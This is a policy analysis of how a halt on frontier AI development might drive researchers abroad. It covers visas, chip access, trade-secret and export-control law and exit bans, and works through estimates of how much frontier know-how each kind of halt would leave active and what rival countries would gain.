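All of these rates are judgements. The cases give a sense of scale and a strong reason to treat citizens and foreigners separately, but the 5%, 15% and 30% figures don't come from any dataset, and another careful reader of the same evidence could defend a middle rate of 10% or 20%. The rates are also averages. Levine found that tenured scientists and those over 55 were less likely to move, so the few hundred people who can lead a frontier training run could move at a quite different rate from everyone else.

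## What stops a researcher from leaving, and what a government can change

Suppose a US halt on frontier AI ends the work of an engineer who trains models at a San Francisco lab, and she wants to continue it abroad. She is an Indian citizen on an H-1B visa. Her two closest colleagues are a Chinese citizen with a green card (permanent residence) and an American. The three have roughly the same knowledge, but the law treats them very differently.

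### A visa and a job

American immigration rules might force the Indian engineer to leave before anyone abroad tries to recruit her. If her job ends, she has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, switch to another kind of visa or leave the country. She would avoid this if her lab moved her to work that the halt still allowed. If the lab instead laid off hundreds of people at once, its foreign staff would have to compete for the same sponsors.

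Britain would be fairly easy to enter. Its Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, and five years of fees and health charges cost about £6,000 at 2025 rates. In July 2023, Canada offered work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders in the United States, and applications reached the limit within two days. Applicants didn't have to commit to moving, so the demand is stronger evidence that they wanted the option than that they would have used it.

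China introduced its K visa in October 2025 for young science and technology graduates, who don't need a Chinese employer to apply. The Straits Times reports that China has also offered foreign scientists lucrative research grants. But researchers with foreign first degrees are rare there, so an engineer who moved there would have few foreign colleagues.

Her Chinese colleague could go back without a visa, unless he has become a US citizen. Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, explain that a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. He might then need a work permit and a residence permit to live in China again.

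The United States has made it harder for foreign workers to enter, which would matter if Britain or China halted first. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a one-time $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers who would get their visas at a consulate abroad. A judge in Washington upheld the fee that December, according to Fragomen, an immigration law firm. A Massachusetts court later struck it down, and in July 2026 an appeals court refused to pause that ruling, according to Ogletree, an employment law firm.

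The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a $103,265 fee through the ordinary rule-making process (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). Trump also extended the original order to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026), although courts had blocked the fee it imposed (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

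A frontier lab could easily pay the fee, but a university hiring a junior researcher probably couldn't. The fee might also make the Indian engineer hesitate to leave during a short halt, because an employer might have to pay it to bring her back under a new petition.

US limits on Chinese students affect future staff more than current ones. Since 2020 a presidential order has barred graduate students with ties to Chinese institutions that support the military. CSET estimated in 2021 that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. In May 2025 the State Department promised to "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, but three months later Trump said that 600,000 of them were welcome. Students choosing between the United States and China therefore can't be sure what the policy will be in five years.

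### Enough chips

A new job is of limited use to the engineer if the lab has too few chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, of which a well-run training job might use 40%. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore take

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds

or about 290,000 chip-days. With 5,000 chips, that's 58 days. At the price Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about $156 million. A run ten times as large, in the same time, would take 50,000 chips and about $1.6 billion.

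A lab also has to pay for computing beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work, rather than on the final training of the models it released. A lab that could barely afford one big run would have little left to test new recruits' ideas.

If the American government halted frontier AI, it could most easily make leaving harder for researchers by restricting foreign labs' access to chips. American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, and the government already requires licences to export many of them. It could refuse licences for exports to any lab that hired people to continue the forbidden work. It would also have to stop those labs from renting chips in foreign data centres, where the chips may belong to an American company and the customer may be hard to identify.

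### Secrets, files and non-competes

An engineer who copies her lab's training code before leaving risks prison. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Ding had copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them, while founding a company in China. Economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government, carries up to 15 years per count, and ordinary trade-secret theft carries up to ten.

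A company can also sue, as xAI did in 2025 when it accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking confidential files before starting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. Both cases involved files, which leave traces. It would be much harder to prove that the Indian engineer had told a new colleague which of two training methods failed.

California law also makes it unusually easy to change jobs. It voids almost all non-compete agreements, even those signed in another state. Californian courts reject the argument that a new job would inevitably lead someone to disclose trade secrets, so to block a move, a lab generally needs evidence that the researcher took secrets or threatened to use them.

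A researcher in Britain would be more constrained, because courts there enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year with some British staff. Like garden leave, such clauses could last longer than a lab's lead over its nearest rival. Someone planning a halt would have reason to oppose the three-month cap on non-competes that the British government proposed in 2023 but did not put into law.

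Trade-secret law is also a weak barrier because it protects the secret's owner, so Google could let its London staff use everything its California staff know. A halt on frontier work would therefore need its own rule.

### Export rules on knowledge

American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. If the lab's source code were on the control list, showing it to the Indian engineer in San Francisco would count as sending it to India, and the lab might need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to her Chinese colleague, because he has a green card.

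US export controls barely affect AI labs for now, because they exempt published research and don't cover most methods for training language models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind it. If the US halted frontier AI, it could add training methods to the control list. An American researcher would then need a licence to teach them in Toronto, and foreign staff in the US would lose access to them.

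Companies may respond by avoiding foreign staff, which can break anti-discrimination law. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-compliance checks discriminated against some non-citizens. Companies could easily treat a control meant for a few training methods as a reason not to hire Chinese people.

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. A draft revision of 16 October 2026 would add 40 entries, including 23 in AI, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. The draft covers overseas deployment of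 models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The draft lists technologies, not occupations, so a Chinese engineer who takes a job in Singapore hasn't exported anything merely by arriving. But if the engineer explained a listed method to the new employer, officials could well treat that as an export. China's regulations on technology imports and exports define an export as moving technology abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and they expressly include technical secrets and technical services. Ordinary employment isn't obviously "trade" or "cooperation", so much depends on how officials interpret those words.

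Founders are more exposed than employees to China's outbound investment rules. These now cover technical services and technology contributed in exchange for shares, according to *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun. The rules would probably apply to a founder who moved a startup's methods into a new Singapore company.

Separate Chinese rules on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, go further. In CSET's translation, they cover both items leaving China and Chinese citizens providing such items to foreigners. If China listed frontier training methods as dual-use, the rules as written could apply to the colleague with the green card in San Francisco. China could do little to enforce them there, but he might worry about his next visit to his parents.

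### The American rule that followed citizens to China

The United States has already tried a rule that applies to people even when they are abroad. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted how "US persons" could support advanced chipmaking in China. The term includes American citizens and companies, green-card holders, and anyone physically in the United States. They needed a licence to supply or service items for factories making the most advanced chips, even if nothing about the items was American.

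The effect on staff was immediate. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. American suppliers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory chip maker, and the company reportedly asked American citizens in core technical posts to leave. At the time, The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

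Some people gave up their American citizenship to keep their jobs. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had become an American citizen during a long career in Silicon Valley, but AMEC's annual report in 2025 listed him as a Chinese citizen again. The rule also didn't stop Chinese progress. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China, more advanced than many people had expected.

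The rule worked fast mainly because employers obeyed it. ASML and the American suppliers had too much to lose in the United States to challenge it in court. A Chinese AI lab with no American business has less reason to comply. AI researchers can also advise a foreign lab from home, whereas chip engineers have to visit a factory whose location is widely known.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department exempted people who worked for companies that were based in the United States or certain allied countries and weren't controlled by Chinese owners. This spared chip companies like ASML from sorting staff by nationality. An AI halt that copied the exemption would let American researchers continue frontier AI work in London.

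Congress would probably also have to pass a new law for frontier AI. The 2022 rule drew on powers over Americans who help foreigners build weapons of mass destruction. A closer model might be the Atomic Energy Act, which requires Americans to get permission before helping to produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad.

A ban on citizens' work abroad would bind the people least likely to leave. At the middle rates from the previous section, 25% of foreigners and 5% of citizens leave. Of 100 researchers, half of them foreign, 12.5 foreigners and 2.5 citizens would leave without a ban, a total of 15. If every citizen obeyed the ban, the total would fall to 12.5. If half of the foreigners had green cards and they all obeyed too, it would fall to 6.25. But they could give up their green cards, and the Indian engineer would be free of the ban as soon as her plane left American airspace.

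### Permission to leave

Most governments let people leave, even those they would rather keep. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, but allows legal limits necessary for purposes such as national security. The United States has ratified the treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

China increasingly uses exit restrictions to protect its technology. According to CISTEC, a Japanese centre for information on trade controls, China reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving in March 2026 during a review of the company's sale to Meta. Manus is an AI agent company with Chinese roots, based in Singapore. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China blocked the sale in April. Even after a company moves abroad, China can evidently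 still stop its founder from leaving if the founder is in the country.

Beijing has also stopped some senior AI engineers from travelling abroad because it fears that Western companies will poach them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which cites reports from May about staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

China's State Council Order 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026, lets government departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* notes that this ban has no fixed limit, while two other kinds of exit ban in the order last from six months to three years.

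The order as written is narrower than the reported practice. According to Song and Guan, officials can't ban somebody from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and must normally explain the facts, the legal basis and the available remedies in writing beforehand. They can skip the explanation in cases involving national security or a criminal investigation, which might include most frontier AI cases. China's internet regulator says the rules don't target ordinary travellers.

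If officials did stop Alibaba or DeepSeek engineers who had broken no rule, they must have relied on something else, perhaps employers' internal approvals. Song and Guan stress that an employer's refusal isn't a legal exit ban. But it may still deter an engineer who wants to keep the job.

Together, the order and the October draft could still apply to someone who has not yet moved. Song and Guan warn companies that oral communications or remote access might count as transferring controlled technology. An engineer in Hangzhou who described a listed method in a video job interview could already have broken the rules, and officials could then stop the engineer at the airport. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, compares the order with the American deemed-export rule. That rule limits what technology a foreigner may learn about, whereas the order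 can stop a citizen who already knows the technology from leaving China.

The United States has also kept a scientist from leaving. In 1950 it took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Officials began deportation proceedings but then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955 and led China's missile programme. The secrets he knew were out of date by then, but he still had the skill to do the work, and five years under suspicion can't have made him more willing to stay.

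### What a halting government could do

Changing the visa rules would cost almost nothing and would probably be the cheapest measure. The government could suspend the 60-day limit for people who lose frontier jobs and let them work for any employer outside the banned field, so that the researchers it most needs to keep don't have to leave because of the halt. Opponents could reasonably object that a foreign researcher shouldn't get better treatment than a foreign accountant who loses a job. But the government would have eliminated the researcher's job deliberately, and the accountant's departure wouldn't help anybody build a dangerous AI system.

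A government could also pay researchers to do other work, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists. Paying 3,000 people $500,000 each would cost $1.5 billion a year, about the price of 48,000 H100s. The same sum would cover $5 million each for 300 people who lead training runs. Even $5 million wouldn't match the largest private offers, but researchers who have doubts about frontier AI might accept much less.

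Safety research can make models more capable, because a better way to find out why a model fails may also help improve it. The government could reduce this risk by funding work on computer security, on checking that other countries comply with a halt, or on narrow medical systems. Some safety research also needs a capable model to study, and the American bill's ban on possessing systems with "precursor" traits might outlaw such research unless Congress added an exception.

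A ban on citizens' work abroad is easy to write but hard to enforce. Opponents would say that it punishes people for a job that is legal where they do it. Supporters can reply that democracies already impose such bans on nuclear and military assistance, and that a halt justified by the risk of extinction gives at least as strong a reason for one.

That reply is convincing in principle, but it does nothing about enforcement.

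Extradition can be slow, as Daniel Duggan's case shows. American prosecutors accuse the former Marine pilot of training Chinese military pilots around 2010 to 2012, which he denies. Australia arrested him in 2022 and approved his extradition only in December 2024. China has no extradition treaty with the United States and wouldn't have arrested him. Extradition also usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, so Britain couldn't send back an American for training a large model unless British law forbade that too.

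Agreements with likely destinations would therefore make the other measures work better. Britain, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea could forbid the same training runs, or at least refuse to license labs that hired people to continue them. These countries would give up a rare chance to recruit some of the world's best researchers, so they would want something in return, perhaps chips or a share of the paid research. The United States won similar cooperation in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment after American pressure. China, the destination that matters most for an American halt, would be much harder to persuade.

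Exit controls would cover the people whom a ban based on citizenship misses. American regulations still let officials stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy could use that person's scientific training. But using this power on hundreds of Indian, Chinese and European engineers who had committed no crime would be a grave step. After the China Initiative, many people would expect officials to apply it mainly to those of Chinese descent. The controls might also backfire, since a rumour of them would give researchers a reason to leave immediately.

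Defenders could answer that a narrow version would avoid the worst of this. A court could restrict only people with specific knowledge, for the few months while it stays valuable, with full pay and a right of appeal. But paid leave by agreement could achieve much of the same delay without forcing anyone to stay, so it is worth trying first.

### Foreign-born staff as an asset and a leak

People who favour open immigration argue that an engineer from Beijing who works in San Francisco both adds to American research and is unavailable to a Chinese lab. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most such researchers stay for years. Turning them away would send many of them to work for competitors.

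People who want tighter limits can accept all of this and still worry about leaks. One employee who takes the data mixture to a rival can do great harm, even if the others are loyal. The Chinese government can put pressure on relatives at home, and a 2017 law requires Chinese citizens to support its intelligence work. Some people return to China with no bad intentions, as Yao Shunyu did when he left OpenAI for Tencent, but still take years of frontier experience with them.

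In ordinary times, openness seems to be the better policy, at least for a country whose labs depend as heavily on foreigners as America's do. Security measures such as limiting who can see the weights and logging large downloads also address leaks more directly than a passport check does. They would catch American thieves too.

If the United States halts frontier AI, the engineer from Beijing can no longer contribute to its frontier research. The country still benefits greatly from her not working for a foreign lab, but only while she stays, and the halt has removed her main reason for staying.

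The argument for restricting the immigration of AI researchers is stronger than usual when a halt is approaching. Suppose American labs hire 100 foreigners, half of whom would otherwise have joined rival labs, and 25 of the 100 leave after a halt to continue frontier work for those rivals. The rivals then have 25 experienced people instead of 50 inexperienced ones. They are better off if working in America more than doubled each person's value, which it may well have for someone who has led a large training run.

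Once the halt has begun, though, expelling foreign staff would be one of the worst things a government could do, because it would give rivals experienced people. A government would do better to keep them, and even to invite researchers from countries that haven't halted to do permitted work. Leaks also become less of a concern over time, because a halted lab produces no new secrets to replace those that go out of date.

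## A worked estimate for three kinds of halt

Suppose the world's frontier know-how comes to 100 units, and the United States, which holds 31 of them, halts. The other countries carry on with 69. Researchers who hold a tenth of the American know-how, or 3.1 units, then move abroad and resume the work. If they are half as effective there as at home, they add 1.55 units. The world then has 70.55 units at work instead of 100, and the countries outside the halt have gained about 2%.

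The same calculation works for any halt, with three inputs:

- s is the halting group's share of the world's frontier know-how before the halt.
- m is the share of the group's researchers, weighted by what they know, who leave and resume frontier work.
- e is their effectiveness after the move, where 1 means they are as useful as before.

The results are

know-how still active = (1 − s) + s·m·e

gain to everyone outside = s·m·e ÷ (1 − s)

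An engineer who emigrates and takes a job at a bank doesn't count towards m. The formula adds up know-how person by person. This understates what secrets would add in the first months, because a few leavers can take most of the secrets with them.

### The three cases

Nobody can measure s directly. The simplest substitute is The Economist's count of lead authors at NeurIPS 2025, which gives 31% for an American halt and 69% for a joint halt with China.

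An estimate for a joint halt by the United States and its allies must also include researchers in the allied countries. The *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference data, lists 9,058 authors in the United States and 5,063 in six possible partners: South Korea (1,120), Britain (1,044), Germany (924), Singapore (777), Canada (743) and Australia (455). That is 0.56 authors in the partner countries for every author in the United States. If the same ratio holds among lead authors, the seven countries have 49% of the world's lead authors.

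The table holds m at 0.1 and e at 0.5, so only s changes. The last row uses an assumed 75% instead of the author share, to represent know-how inside labs.

| Halt | s | Know-how still active | Gain to everyone outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 31% | 70% | 2.3% |
| United States and six partners | 49% | 53% | 4.8% |
| United States and China | 69% | 35% | 11% |
| United States alone, lab know-how | 75% (assumed) | 29% | 15% |

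If France, Japan and Switzerland joined the six partners and together added about 290 lead authors, the coalition's share would reach 54% and the outside gain would reach 5.9%. A total of 290 is plausible, since Canada alone has 140.

The 75% is a guess. It is well above 31% because the three leading labs are American and much of what their staff know is never presented at a conference. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025. The match with the 75% figure is a coincidence, since owning chips doesn't prove that a country's researchers are the best at using them.

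The unrounded Carnegie shares reported by The Information give gains of 2.6% for an American halt and 15% for a joint one. The choice of tracker hardly affects the first result but adds about a third to the second, because a joint halt leaves such a small share outside it that a few percentage points make a big difference.

For an American halt, m = 0.1 is reasonable because it falls between the low and middle rates of leaving suggested by earlier restrictions, 5% and 15%. For a joint halt, the middle rates were 15% for researchers in the United States and about 6% for those in China. Weighted by each country's number of lead authors, these average 10%, which matches m, so the 11% gain still holds.

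That average could be too high, because both rates are for a case where a country with a capable lab stays open, and a joint halt would close nearly all of those labs. It could also be too low, because Chinese researchers might become easier to recruit. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies have been giving engineers shares to keep them. A halt would probably make an AI lab's shares worth much less, so engineers would lose less by leaving.

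A coalition should have a lower m than the United States alone, because a researcher who moves from San Francisco to London can't resume frontier work if Britain has halted too. Adding partners therefore raises s and lowers m, so the 4.8% in the table is probably too high.

### Why concentration works both ways

In both rows for an American halt, the same fraction of researchers leaves. If American know-how is 75% of the total instead of 31%, the halt leaves 29% of the work active instead of 70%, but the outside gain rises from 2.3% to 15%.

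This happens because each departure is measured against a smaller base. Suppose researchers who hold 1% of the halting group's know-how move and lose none of their effectiveness. The countries outside gain

s ÷ (1 − s) per cent

which is 0.46% when s is 31%, 3% when s is 75% and 9% when s is 90%.

An opponent of a halt could quote the 15% and a supporter the 29%, though both figures describe the same halt. The 15% is how much faster the remaining countries' know-how has grown because of migration, and it doesn't show that the halt has failed. The outside countries would need 50 more units to reach the 75 that the United States held before, so two-thirds of American know-how would have to move with no loss of effectiveness, and none of the historical cases comes near that.

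A joint halt might have a much higher s than the author counts suggest. Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's data on notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train the frontier models in that data. If they also held 95% of the know-how, the same m and e would leave only about 10% of the world's know-how active. That is still nearly double the 5% that the other countries held before the halt, though most of them would be starting from very little.

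The formula also averages the gain over everyone outside, but emigrants would probably cluster in a few places. In the first row of the table, they bring about 1.6% of the world's know-how. If they all went to Canada, which has 2.4% of lead authors, Canada's share would grow by 65%. So one country or lab could gain a lot even if the average gain is small. Dividing by a particular rival's know-how instead of by 1 − s gives that rival's gain if all the emigrants went there.

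### If Chinese-trained researchers went home

For an American halt, the rival most people have in mind is China, and the likeliest people to move there are researchers who took their first degree in China. The Carnegie Endowment's sample has about 1,250 of them in the United States and 4,174 researchers of any origin in China. If 30% of the 1,250 went back, China would gain 375 people:

375 ÷ 4,174 ≈ 9%

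The Economist's shares give the same answer. The United States would lose about 11% of its authors.

In the group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 10% went to China over six years. For 30% to go within two years, the annual rate would have to be more than nine times as high. A 30% share would also exceed the middle estimate for foreigners during a halt, which was 25% to all destinations.

The 9% is a count of people, so it leaves out both their loss of effectiveness and what they know. With e at 0.5, China's effective gain would be about 4.5%. Inside the labs the result could be much larger. Suppose the United States holds 75 units of know-how and China 15, and that Chinese-trained researchers hold a third of the American total, about the same as their share of authors. If 30% of them return at half effectiveness, they bring

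75 × 1/3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3.75 units

and China gains 25%. If they hold only 15% of the American total, the lower limit suggested by OpenAI's credits for GPT-5, the gain is 11%. All four inputs are assumptions, and the 15 units for China are borrowed from its share of computing clusters. Still, the example shows why "9% more researchers" could be a poor guide to how much a few Chinese labs would benefit.

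### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time to show where better evidence would help. It starts from a middle case for an American halt, with s = 53%, m = 15% and e = 0.5. The 53% is the share of notable AI models in 2025 with at least one author at an American institution (50 of 95 in Stanford HAI's chapter). Notable models reflect lab work more closely than conference papers do, though many are far from the frontier.

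| Input changed | Value | Know-how still active | Gain to everyone outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Middle case | 51% | 8.3% |
| Halting country's share, s | 31% | 71% | 3.4% |
| | 75% | 31% | 22.5% |
| Share who leave, m | 5% | 49% | 2.8% |
| | 30% | 55% | 17% |
| Effectiveness, e | 0.25 | 49% | 4.2% |
| | 0.75 | 53% | 12.5% |

The amount of know-how still active depends far more on s than on anything else. Moving s from its low to its high value changes the result by 40 percentage points, compared with 7 for m and 4 for e. In the middle case, an American halt stops most of the American work even at the high rate of leaving. For someone who only wants to know how much of the world's frontier research a halt would stop, a good estimate of s is therefore more useful than a precise estimate of migration.

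The outside gain, by contrast, varies about sevenfold with s, sixfold with m and threefold with e. A government can influence m much more than s, because s is already set by the day of the halt.

The range for e is the least well supported, because no study measures how much a frontier researcher loses by moving to a weaker lab. By METR's figures for Anthropic, losing all AI help would lower e to about 0.6. Losing colleagues and chips would lower it further, but e could exceed 1 if a newcomer made everyone else at the new lab better. The estimate of 0.5 is a compromise between these possibilities, and 0.3 or 0.7 would be just as defensible.

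The inputs also tend to move together. A foreign government that offered a whole team jobs and plenty of chips would raise both m and e. With both at their high values and s still at 53%, the outside gain is 25%. If all three inputs are low, the gain is 0.6%, and if all three are high, it's 68%. These extremes are unlikely, but the gain depends so much on the inputs that a single figure is of little use without them.

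### Common mistakes

Dividing one source's counts by another's total can badly distort the estimate. Stanford HAI's chapter attributes 50 notable models to the United States and 30 to China, together 84% of its total of 95. Stanford HAI's online summary has newer counts, 59 and 35, but no new total. Dividing those by the old total would give 99%. With m = 0.1 and e = 0.5, this would raise the estimated gain for the rest of the world from 27% to 470%.

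Sources can also use different units. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) divides each paper equally among the institutions behind it, so a paper from Tsinghua, Berkeley and Oxford counts as a third of a paper for each. By that method, upper-middle-income countries, the group that includes China, produced 29% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers with a known location, which excludes about a fifth of the papers. This figure shouldn't be added to The Economist's 31% for the United States, because the two are shares of different totals. The sum would put a joint halt at 60%, well below the 69% from lead authors alone.

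The coalition figure of 49% also mixes sources, but only the ratio between countries comes from Paper Copilot, which is safer than using its counts. Canada is the one partner whose lead authors can be checked exactly. Its ratio to the United States is 8.2% in Paper Copilot's data and 7.7% in The Economist's.

When estimating m, it is easy to mistake a stock for a flow. About 36% of NeurIPS authors in the United States took their first degree in China, but this is a stock and doesn't imply that 36% of American researchers would leave. A net flow doesn't give m either, because it doesn't show how many people left.

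Even without a halt, about 4.5% of researchers would leave over two years at the ordinary rate of 2.3% a year. Nearly all of the 5% in the low estimate might therefore have left anyway, and the halt would have caused very little of the resulting gain abroad.

Conference data often count the same person more than once. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) has one record for each paper, so someone with several papers can appear several times. Its totals for China, the United States and the six partners add up to 26,167, more than the 25,677 authors the Carnegie Endowment counted at the whole conference. The most frequent name in the 2025 data appears on 25 papers, though it may belong to more than one person. Repeats have little effect on a ratio between two countries if they are about equally common in both, but they make a country's share unreliable when the world total comes from another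 source.

The formula allows a subtler kind of double counting. Google DeepMind's London staff should be counted either inside the halting group or outside it, depending on whom the halt binds, and they shouldn't count towards m if they haven't moved.

An estimate that ignores chips at the destination will usually set e too high. According to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's figures, the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the capacity, because it relies more on weaker chips.

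With its 72% share of computing capacity, the United States has more than five times as much capacity per lead author as the rest of the world. Much of that capacity serves customers, and many lead authors never use it, so the ratio is only a rough indication of what emigrants would give up.

Chips also make e depend on how many people arrive. Suppose 200 researchers join a foreign lab that has enough spare chips for 50. If the first 50 work at 0.8 of their old effectiveness and the other 150 at 0.1, the average is

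(50 × 0.8 + 150 × 0.1) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.28

Those 200 people add 55 researchers' worth of work, compared with 40 from the first 50 alone. Keeping e at 0.5 would have given an estimate of 100.
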